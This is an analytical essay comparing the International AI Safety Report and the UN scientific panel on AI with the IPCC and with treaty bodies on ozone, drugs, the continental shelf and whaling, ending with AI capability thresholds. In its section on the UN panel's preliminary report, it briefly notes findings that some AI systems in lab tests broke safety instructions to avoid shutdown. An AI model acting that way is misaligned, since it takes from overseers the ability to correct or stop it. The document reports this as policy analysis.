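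Those countries argue that a rushed schedule shuts out scientists from poorer countries, who have less money for research and find it harder to take time off for unpaid work. Some people with no oil interests partly agree. Aditi Mukherji, an IPCC author, told the Hindustan Times (*Even in the debate over the timeline of climate reports*) that a long cycle would give researchers time to fill large gaps in knowledge about adaptation. India also pointed out that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science volume would be out by then.

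The argument about inclusion is less convincing because the poorest countries don't agree with it. The least developed countries' negotiating group called the delay "a betrayal" of vulnerable countries, which need the volumes on impacts and mitigation most. Critics accuse the oil producers of stalling to avoid pressure over their emissions. Russia's economy ministry replied that tying science to a political calendar threatens the IPCC's independence. Motives are hard to prove and probably differ between countries such as Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

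The Addis Ababa session also ended without a budget. The United States, the largest funder, had left the IPCC in January, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) described a "serious funding crisis". Nearly 120 of the assessment's 664 authors then signed an open letter promising to continue their work, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. They warned that an assessment can't serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it was meant to inform.

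Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments met again online in December and agreed on a 2027 budget, but put off the timetable until a March session in Singapore. The IPCC announced that work could continue on all its planned reports. Vautard called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

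Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned in April that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted to wait until 2029 will get at least part of that delay, although the Panel never agreed to it.

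## Scientific panels on AI that governments do not edit

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, but experts decide the final wording of the two main international reports on AI, without needing government approval.

An early proposal for an expert-led assessment appeared on 27 October 2023, five days before an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for experts to report regularly on what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what dangers they posed. The panel would have no power to regulate or make policy, and it would leave subjects other than safety and security to other bodies.

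The seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. They wanted the panel to protect companies' intellectual property so that developers would share detailed information. That would give the panel evidence that academics can't easily get. It would also give companies some influence, since one that disliked a report could share less the following year. The authors wanted the panel to have stable funding and independence from politics, but left its funding sources and governance structure for later discussion.

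The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, opposed the idea after the summit in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It argued that such a panel could go beyond summarising research and end up approving AI models before they reach the market. It also cited complaints that the IPCC is too pessimistic, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can stack the author teams with allies.

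Neither of the AI assessments that followed has any power to approve models. The complaint about stacked teams is a reason to keep governments further from the work than the IPCC does, as Suleyman and colleagues proposed. As for pessimism, other critics accuse the IPCC of being too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. The charge of conformity is harder to dismiss, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one of the two AI reports and co-chairs the panel that writes the other.

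### The case for two different reports

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, held with an Oxford research group. It argued that one report couldn't do everything people wanted. Including more countries makes the findings easier to accept but slows the work. Covering every country's concerns blurs the focus. Peer-reviewed papers are a sound basis for a report, but much of the latest evidence is inside companies.

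They proposed two tracks. In the first, the UN would run a slow process in which governments and scientists produced a broad report together over several years, much as they do at the IPCC. Officials who had worked through the evidence would be more willing to act on it. In the second, independent academics would report at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would stay out of the drafting, because forecasts and scenarios are especially easy to politicise.

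Pouget and colleagues also considered the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. Governments give it data and comment on its drafts but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this light involvement would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee doesn't address the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and it has only 31 member countries. They warned that a purely scientist-led UN report on AI might dilute the material on risk without gaining the political support that comes from involving states.

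They found no ideal host for the expert report. The national AI safety institutes had technical staff, but only a small group of friendly countries had set them up. The OECD, which has 38 mostly wealthy members, was good at annual reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings scientific organisations together, looked more independent but often raised its money project by project. They suggested that, in the meantime, Britain might have to keep running the report it had started.

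### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned that report at Bletchley, with support from 28 countries and the EU, and asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full one in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

According to the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the 30 countries invited to Bletchley, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel. Nominees can be officials or academics. On the UK government's July 2025 list, Canada's nominee was its chief science adviser and Brazil's was a university professor.

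Nominees advise the chair but can't block anything. A team of more than 30 people writes the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The nominees, senior academics, civil society groups and companies then review a consolidated draft. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text.

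Under the procedures, the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and if a dispute persists, the report can note the dissenting view. In the interim version, Ireland's nominee recorded a concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". This appears only as a brief note, whereas an IPCC delegation with the same complaint could have held up the summary.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the previous one. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly so that the report would complement the new UN panel's work. They also added more specific scenarios and forecasts, using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Pouget and colleagues expected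 governments to fight over this sort of material if they took part in the drafting.

The published list of nominating countries for 2026 includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. American companies reviewed the draft anyway, and many of the writers and advisers work at American universities.

Governments do not edit this report, but it depends heavily on Britain, which chose the chair and wrote the procedures. Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Pouget and colleagues wanted the report to have a permanent home and a long-term mandate so that it wouldn't depend on one country's continued interest.

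### How much say governments would have at the UN

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create their own scientific panel on AI. They took another eleven months to settle the panel's terms.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, later described the main dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He said developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, as well as more say in nominating the experts. The richer countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies.

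Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that followed the talks, reported in June that the developing countries' bloc and China couldn't support the draft and were insisting on the primacy of member states. Iran took the hardest line, demanding that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (Tech Policy Press, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*).

Most prominent AI researchers work in rich countries, so a panel chosen on reputation alone would favour those countries even if their governments did not interfere. A country with few such researchers may reasonably think that only its diplomats can get its concerns on the agenda. But letting governments choose the experts also lets them keep out their critics.

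The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the group behind the earlier workshop, proposed a different way to approve the text in its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). An Advisory Council would approve the final report, by a two-thirds vote if it couldn't reach consensus, so one country alone could not have held up the text. UN members instead chose to have no approval step.

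### The terms of resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without recommending any, and it can add shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can't examine the uses that worry rival powers most.

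The 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They have the legal status of UN experts on mission, so they promise not to take instructions about their work from any government or other source.

The resolution required the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to seek outstanding expertise, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. As a small concession to developing countries, he also had to give nominations "due consideration". No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees couldn't serve.

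More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in the five weeks to 31 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About one in 65 got a place. Guterres sent the General Assembly 40 names for the 40 seats, so governments had no spare candidates to choose from.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, voted against. The other 74 UN members abstained or didn't vote. Two of the panel's members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are nevertheless listed under the United States.

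Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member should stay out of a discussion.

The Secretary-General supplies the panel's staff from existing UN resources. Governments, companies and foundations can also contribute if their contributions are made public. Oweke writes that governments distrusted UN agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and donations, and didn't want the UN's digital technologies office to run the secretariat. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies. The text has some protection because the people who help edit and draft it answer to the panel on its content, and according to the FAQ, the findings are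 "not subject to UN review or approval".

The resolution leaves out the rules of procedure. At the IPCC, governments decide how authors prepare reports, settle disagreements and handle conflicts of interest. UN members couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and, in Oweke's account, passed a vague text because it was politically convenient. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules and then apply them. This gives the panel unusual freedom, but because governments never agreed to the procedure, a government that dislikes a finding can more easily attack how the panel reached it.

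### The preliminary report and the Geneva dialogue

The members first met on 3 March 2026. They elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, so the panel isn't led only by scientists. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, they published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July.

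The panel's central warning is that safeguards aren't keeping pace with what AI can do. It cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, will do as they are told.

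The panel's report focuses more than the International AI Safety Report on how unevenly AI is distributed among countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Both reports describe the same "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late. The safety report adds that acting too early can lock in measures that don't work.

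On 6 and 7 July, governments and other participants met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel had prepared the report for this meeting, but participants had only five days to read it beforehand. At the launch, Guterres had told governments "do not wait", according to UN News. But the dialogue cannot regulate, and the resolution provides only for its co-chairs to write a summary. No government has to respond to the panel's findings or explain why it ignores them.

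The panel's work will probably be used more formally in 2027. In May, the panel will present its next annual report at a second dialogue in New York. The United Nations (2026) describes this report as the panel's first comprehensive one. The dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, and the results will feed into a UN review of the Global Digital Compact.

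### Critics of the panel

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from dominating, but it doesn't cap the industry's total. These members probably know things about current systems that most academics don't, but their presence makes the lack of conflict-of-interest rules more serious.

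A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pressed this point in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions. The report also didn't include declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. The critics asked for published declarations, a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding. They have a good case, because these changes would be fairly cheap and wouldn't give governments control of the text. They also aren't hostile to the panel, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

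They also complained that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. The report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. Forty experts from such different fields must have disagreed about something important, but readers can't see who disagreed or about what. Ireland's short note in the other report was more informative.

The resolution gives governments no opportunity to approve the text of the panel's reports, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. Tucker and colleagues therefore had weaker grounds for calling it unclear whether states can filter the reports.

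Critics disagree about whether the panel pays too much attention to advanced AI or too little. Tucker and colleagues thought it had prioritized frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms that existing systems cause. The American Enterprise Institute, in *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, worried instead that the UN would mix research on safety with its broader goals for economic and social development. It also pointed out that members receive no pay, which makes it harder for scientists with few resources to take part. The IPCC has the same problem.

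Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the definition of AI systems in the panel's report as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD had defined AI as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped that phrase in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adopted much of the new wording but added that an AI system is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The panel's definition leaves out both objectives and design. Salvaggio argues that this hides the people responsible for AI systems, and he connects it to Bengio's concern about AI that acts in ways its designers don't anticipate.

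Salvaggio himself quotes a passage of the panel's report that identifies design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, so the panel hadn't forgotten the people who make them. A report on AI risks also needs a definition that covers behaviour nobody intended. But he is right that such wording can spread, as the OECD's did to European law. A parliament that used the panel's definition in a liability law would have to specify separately who is responsible. The panel could help by mentioning developers in its next definition.

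### Speed, independence and reach

The UN panel is quite different from the slow, state-approved process that Pouget and colleagues had recommended. Like the International AI Safety Report, it aims to report every year, and its own experts control the text.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first publication | Six months from the Bletchley summit to the interim version | Ten months from the resolution, or four from the first meeting |
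| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who chose the experts | Britain chose the chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Final say on the text | The chair, with the writing team | The 40 members |
| Secretariat | British government institute and Mila | UN digital technologies office, with other agencies |
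| Role of other governments | About 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | All UN members can question the co-chairs, up to twice a year |

Both are much faster than the IPCC. The UN panel saved time by leaving wider consultation with outside experts until after its preliminary report, whereas the safety report went through outside review before publication. Even annual reports may be too slow for AI. The length of task that a system can complete more than triples in a year if it doubles every seven months, and grows eightfold if it doubles every four. Both groups can publish shorter updates between annual reports.

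The UN panel has better formal protection from any single government, because its members have a legal duty to refuse instructions and the whole Assembly appoints them. The safety report has a clearer review process and a way to record dissent. Besides Bengio, the two share Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

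The UN panel reaches more countries than the 2026 safety report, but neither panel nor report has had much formal support from the American government, which voted against the panel's members and is not listed among the countries that nominated advisers for the safety report. China takes part in both. No government has had to accept either body's findings sentence by sentence, as IPCC members do with their summaries, so a government can welcome an AI report and later dispute its findings without contradicting itself.

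Governments can't rewrite the UN panel's reports, but they can change the panel through the General Assembly, which can decide during the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. Countries that wanted a closer link between governments and the panel will then have another chance to ask for one.

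## Treaties that give scientific findings legal force

A few treaties give expert findings legal consequences, whereas governments can ignore the UN panel's reports on AI without breaking any rule. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten its limits after a scientific review, and the new limits bind every member. A drug treaty makes the World Health Organization's view of the medical facts decisive. Under the law of the sea, a country's claim to the seabed becomes permanent if the country follows the advice of a commission of earth scientists.

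Governments still take the last step in all three cases, but the experts' finding restricts their choices or makes one choice much more valuable.

### Ozone limits that tighten without ratification

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol* (EUR-Lex) required countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to 50% of the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. That figure was a compromise between governments, and nobody claimed it would save the ozone layer.

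The negotiators expected the science to improve, so Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires a review at least every four years. Members convene expert panels, which now cover the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of substitutes. The amended treaty, reproduced in Pick-upau's *Montreal Protocol*, connects the review to the limits: "Based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6, the Parties may decide" whether to change them. The treaty calls such a change an adjustment.

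A proposed adjustment has to reach all members at least six months before they meet. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the adjustment passes with two-thirds of those voting, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An earlier rule required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the members' total consumption, according to the amendment text published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. That gave the biggest consumers a great deal of power. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the 198 members, so without the requirement for a majority of each group, they could outvote everyone else.

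Members have always reached consensus on adjustments. The possibility of a vote probably helps, because a country that objects alone knows it would lose. At the IPCC, where delegates don't vote on the text, a lone objector has more bargaining power.

An adjustment is "binding on all Parties", normally from six months after the UN notifies them, and no parliament has to ratify it. A government that dislikes it must comply or leave the treaty. This transfer of power is real but narrow, because an adjustment can only change the controls on substances the treaty already covers. Adding a substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used both procedures at their meeting in September 1997. The adjustments took effect on 4 June 1998 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting*, 1997), but the amendment didn't take effect until November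 1999.

Members tightened the limits on CFCs twice in the early 1990s. By 1989 the panels had linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole, and it was clear that halving CFC use would still let chlorine build up in the atmosphere. In London in June 1990, members agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000. The next assessment, in 1991, found ozone loss over populated latitudes in spring and summer, and the technology panel found that industry could replace nearly all CFCs by the mid-1990s. In Copenhagen in November 1992, members moved the deadline for developed countries to the start of 1996. Both meetings used the adjustment procedure, according to a United Nations handbook.

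The findings about substitutes probably mattered as much as those about the atmosphere. Large chemical companies were already developing replacements they could sell, so a faster phase-out cost them less than it would have in 1987.

### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide was harder to replace. Farmers inject the gas into soil to kill pests before planting, and exporters fumigate cargo with it. Members brought it under the treaty in 1992.

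Every controlled substance has an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from a tonne of it with that from a tonne of a standard CFC. In 1995 members lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, as University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows. The revised scientific estimate directly changed how compliance was calculated, so a country that used 1,000 tonnes of the gas would then report 600 tonnes of ozone-depleting potential instead of 700. The limits didn't count gas used for quarantine or for treating goods just before shipment, and those uses still have no cap.

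In 1997 members agreed that developed countries would phase out other uses by 2005, except for "critical uses". A use qualified only if the requesting government determined that going without it would cause "a significant market disruption", and if farmers had no feasible substitute. A technical committee reviewed the requests before members decided.

The United States asked the members of the Montreal Protocol to let it use about 39% as much methyl bromide in 2005 as it had in 1991, much of it for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Members deadlocked in Nairobi in November 2003. At a special meeting the following March, they allowed 35% of the 1991 amount but limited new production to 30%, with the rest coming from stocks.

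The committee could judge whether another fumigant killed the same weeds. It was much less able to judge market disruption, because the government requesting the exemption also decided whether disruption would occur, and growers had the best data on costs. Brian Gareau, a sociologist who studied the negotiations, argued in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the process protected California's strawberry growers in ways that harmed the ozone layer. The exemptions shrank as the committee kept asking about alternatives, and by 2016 the American one was below 1% of the 1991 amount. The United States still took about a decade longer than the treaty's official date, which never changed.

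### Drugs and the word "determinative"

Members of the Montreal Protocol don't have to accept its panels' findings. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines, gives scientific findings more force. When a government or WHO proposes a new substance for control, WHO assesses how likely people are to abuse it, how serious the resulting problem is, and how useful the substance is as a medicine. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 governments, then decides whether to place it in one of four schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest.

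The treaty requires the drugs commission to take account of WHO's assessments, which are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", and to bear in mind economic, social, legal and administrative factors (FCDO, 1993). Adding a substance requires the votes of two-thirds of all the commission's members, or 36 votes. The decision takes full effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments, although a country in exceptional circumstances can opt out of some of the controls. If a country appeals, the UN's Economic and Social Council can reverse the decision.

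The clause is an attempt to separate facts from values, a division Sheila Jasanoff found very hard to maintain. The dispute over ketamine tested it. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that usually lets patients keep breathing on their own, so surgeons can use it in hospitals without a ventilator or a reliable oxygen supply. WHO lists it as an essential medicine. People also take it for pleasure, and China had a serious problem with abuse and illegal production.

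In 2014 China proposed placing ketamine in Schedule I. WHO's expert committee advised against any international control, arguing that ketamine abuse didn't threaten public health worldwide and that controls would leave some hospitals without an anaesthetic. By the drugs commission's meeting in March 2015, China had reduced its request to Schedule IV, the mildest. Participants disagreed about whether the commission could lawfully control a drug against WHO's assessment. The commission postponed its decision and asked for more information. WHO's committee repeated its advice that November, and ketamine remains outside the treaty's schedules.

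WHO's advice prevailed, but part of it went beyond medical findings. Under the treaty, WHO assesses whether abuse creates a problem "warranting" international control. Doctors can count overdoses and estimate how many operations depend on a drug, but deciding how many overdoses justify losing some of those operations is a value judgment. Classifying that judgment as medical leaves it to WHO. The clause also works better for blocking controls than for imposing them. A WHO assessment against control is an obstacle for any government that wants it, but controlling a drug that WHO finds dangerous still takes 36 votes.

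The older Single Convention of 1961, which covers cannabis, cocaine and opiates, doesn't make WHO's assessments determinative. Under that treaty, the drugs commission votes on WHO's recommendations by simple majority. In January 2019 WHO recommended six changes to the rules on cannabis. In December 2020 the commission accepted one of them, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention, and removed cannabis from a list of especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. Cannabis stayed on the convention's main list, so most controls continued. The commission rejected the other five recommendations, including one on medicines made from cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis that doesn't cause a high.

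Under the 1971 rules, changing a schedule would have required 36 votes, nine more than the 27 in favor. The weaker clause came with a lower voting threshold, and WHO got at least one of its changes. Some opponents worried that the public would take the change as a sign that cannabis was safe. WHO's pharmacologists had no special authority on how the public would react, and even a determinative clause would have left that question to governments.

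### Geologists and the edge of the continental shelf

A coastal country has rights to the minerals on and under the seabed out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), whatever the geology. Under Article 76 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it can claim more where the continent extends further under water. The rules include a formula:

1. Find the foot of the continental slope, normally where the gradient at its base changes most.
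2. From there, measure 60 nautical miles out, or go as far as the sediment is at least 1% as thick as the distance back to the foot. Sediment 2 kilometres thick would qualify 200 kilometres away. The country can use whichever line lies further out.
3. Stop at 350 nautical miles from the coast, or at 100 nautical miles beyond the point where the water is 2,500 metres deep, whichever is further. On some underwater ridges only the 350-mile limit applies.

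The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf checks the data behind a country's claim. The United Nations' *Annex II. Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf* sets its membership at 21 experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography, whom member states elect for five years and who serve in a personal capacity. Seven of them normally examine each claim. Members who are nationals of the claiming country or who advised it on the claim can't be among the seven, but they can take part when the full commission considers the result. Approval requires two-thirds of the members voting.

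The commission only makes recommendations. But if a country sets the limits of its shelf "on the basis of" them, those limits are "final and binding". This gives governments a reason to follow the advice, because an oil company will be more willing to drill where nobody can reopen the boundary. Countries also pay to gather the data, which spares the commission most of the cost of finding the facts.

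The size of Iceland's claim to the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of the island, depended on how the ridge was classified. If it was a natural part of the continental margin, Iceland could use the depth-based limit and claim a much larger area. Woker (2024), in *Disagreements between the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS)*, recounts that the small group examining the claim agreed with Iceland, though not unanimously. The full commission then considered the matter for two years without inviting Iceland to take part, and rejected the depth-based limit because some members found the data inconclusive. The commission's published text doesn't make clear why the members disagreed.

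A country that disagrees with the recommendations can submit a new or revised claim, which can take years. According to the United Nations' *Submissions to the CLCS*, Iceland applied in April 2009, received recommendations in March 2016, submitted a revised claim with new evidence in March 2021 and received new recommendations in March 2025. As of November 2025, the UN listed no final limits from Iceland for the area.

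Resubmission makes sense when better data could change the answer, but it is less useful when the dispute is about what the treaty means. Britain argued that Ascension Island's underwater extension should be judged on all the geological evidence, while the commission relied on the formula and refused any extended shelf there. More rock samples wouldn't settle which reading of the law was right. *Submissions to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf* (2026) finds that the commission avoids interpretation that goes beyond a scientific and technical assessment. The Ascension case suggests that it can't avoid legal interpretation entirely, since it has to interpret the formula to apply it.

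By January 2024 the commission had issued 40 sets of recommendations, and countries had used only 12 of them to set final limits, according to Woker. The other 28 are not all cases of defiance. She found that countries and the commission settled most disagreements while the claim was still under examination, and a country may also have other reasons to delay.

### Disputed borders and a long queue

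The treaty forbids the commission to prejudice boundaries between neighbouring states. The commission's own rules bar it from considering a claim in a disputed area unless all the states involved agree. Malaysia and Vietnam jointly claimed part of the South China Sea in May 2009, and by November 2025 the commission still hadn't appointed anyone to examine the claim. The commission also declined to make recommendations on one of the areas Japan claimed, after China and South Korea disputed whether the reef there could generate a continental shelf.

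This keeps geologists out of territorial quarrels, in which they have no special expertise. It also lets a neighbour block a scientific review without offering scientific evidence. Wu Shicun, a Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Experts at Xiamen forum warn excessive securitization and politicization undermining global ocean* (2026), complained that some countries were pressing the commission to review disputed claims, which he said had made the disputes worse. China is a party to several of these disputes, and Global Times is a Chinese state-owned newspaper.

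The commission's other large problem is its backlog. A ten-year deadline for early members of the treaty fell in May 2009, and the commission received 35 claims that year. The chair, Campos (2024), told members in *Statement by Mr. Aldino Campos* that 54 claims were waiting and that a new one would wait more than 14 years before examination began. The commission had averaged about two sets of recommendations a year since 2002. It issued four in 2025, but even at that rate it would need more than 13 years to clear the 54 claims.

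Money is part of the reason, because the government that nominates a member pays that member's expenses, and Campos reported large differences in how well governments supported their members. One seat had been empty since 2015. From 2025 the commission planned to meet in New York for 15 weeks a year instead of 21, with more work between sessions. In a June 2026 statement, India still listed the waiting time, the vacancies and the members' conditions of service among its concerns (Kurian, 2026, *Information reported by the Chair of the CLCS*).

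### Who controls the experts

| | Ozone panels | WHO drug assessments | Continental shelf commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the scientists | Treaty members decide the panels' composition | WHO's director-general chooses the expert committee | Treaty members elect them |
| Who approves their text | The panels | WHO | The commission, by two-thirds |
| Who pays | Mostly governments and employers | WHO, with money from governments and donors | The government that nominated each member |
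| Who can overrule them | Treaty members, by leaving the limits alone | The drugs commission on scheduling, then the Economic and Social Council | Nobody can rewrite the advice, but a country can decline to follow it |

Governments don't edit the experts' text line by line in any of the three. WHO's experts are the most independent of the governments whose proposals they assess. The geologists look the most dependent, because governments elect them and cover their expenses, yet their findings may be the hardest to bypass. A country can set its own limits without the commission's approval, but it can't be sure that other countries will respect them.

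### Capability thresholds for AI

The closest equivalent for AI would be a treaty with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra duties begin. A model might cross one when it can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. AI developers already set such thresholds in their own safety policies. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it contains no capability thresholds, so scientists would have nothing to adjust. Governments would have to negotiate the first threshold. The ozone treaty suggests that it doesn't have to be right, provided that members can tighten it later without negotiating a new treaty.

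Computing power is the easiest quantity to measure, and the thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected are based on it. But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, so any fixed threshold gradually becomes a less reliable indicator of danger. A procedure for adjusting the threshold would suit this problem well, and the European Union's AI Act already has something similar. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. A panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. An EU institution makes the final decision, though, which the American and Chinese governments would probably not accept in a treaty between rivals.

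Testing what a model can do is more direct than counting the operations used to train it, but the result depends on the tools, time and instructions that testers give the model. Two competent teams could test the same model and put it on opposite sides of a threshold. A treaty would therefore need to specify the test in some detail, much as Article 76 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea specifies how to draw the outer limit of the continental shelf. Scientists would also need to revise the test as developers learned to train models for it.

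Scientists could determine whether a model passes a specified test, and governments could agree in advance to be bound by the result. Whether the model is safe enough to release is a much more open question, and would invite the kind of argument that growers and governments had over market disruption. Developers would hold most of the evidence about what a delay would cost.

A commission that examined models one at a time would also have to be far quicker than the geologists, because a new AI model can be out of date within months, while the seabed will hardly change in 14 years. The treaty would therefore have to specify what a developer may do while the scientists deliberate. Under the drug convention, a substance normally stays free of international control until governments vote to control it, so the delay over ketamine kept it available to surgeons. If an AI treaty had the same default,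 a developer could release a dangerous model before its tests were finished. If developers had to wait, a slow commission would in effect ban new models, and governments would soon come under pressure to bypass it.

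## Whaling and fishing quotas when politicians can overrule the science

Scientists recommend quotas for whaling and fishing, and governments then set the actual quotas. The gap between the two shows how closely governments follow the advice, which is much harder to measure for a report on climate or AI.

In the 1960s, governments set Antarctic whaling limits higher than scientists advised, and European ministers have often done the same with fishing quotas. Since 1986, the International Whaling Commission has been stricter than its scientists, setting commercial limits of zero even for stocks they thought whalers could safely hunt.

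### Quotas in blue whale units

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governments created by treaty in 1946, began with an Antarctic limit of 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in proportion to the oil they yielded. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* traces the figure to three scientists in the British, Norwegian and American delegations at a wartime conference. They didn't know how many whales there were. They picked a number that would halve the 1937–38 catch and assumed stocks had grown during the war. The Norwegian delegate later admitted the figure was "just a bit too much".

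Counting in units also gave rare species no protection. A gunner who found a blue whale could fill a whole unit with one chase, so killing blue whales remained worthwhile long after they had become scarce.

Lowering the catch limit required three-quarters of the votes, and a government that objected in time was exempt from the new limit. The UK Government's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1959) records that Norway and others objected in 1958 to an amendment that would have held the limit at 14,500 units. The next year Norway and the Netherlands left the treaty after talks on dividing up the catch failed, and the limit stayed at 15,000, according to *International Whaling Commission*.

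In 1960 the Commission asked three fisheries scientists with no official ties to the Antarctic whaling countries to estimate how much catch the whale stocks could sustain. Sidney Holt was one of them, so his account is partly about his own advice being overruled. For the 1964–65 season, scientists advised a limit of 4,000 units. The Commission couldn't agree on a figure, and the whaling countries settled on 8,000 among themselves, then caught about 7,000.

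For the following season the Commission agreed on 4,500 units, with further cuts to come. In Hansard (1965), a British minister welcomed this as evidence that governments would act on the science. *New whaling agreements*, a conservationist account, called the quota "an unrealistic figure" that most countries had accepted to keep up the pretence of an agreement.

### A formula for catch limits

In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season (US Congress, 1982). According to the IWC, the two main reasons were that scientists lacked the information to apply the existing rules and that governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

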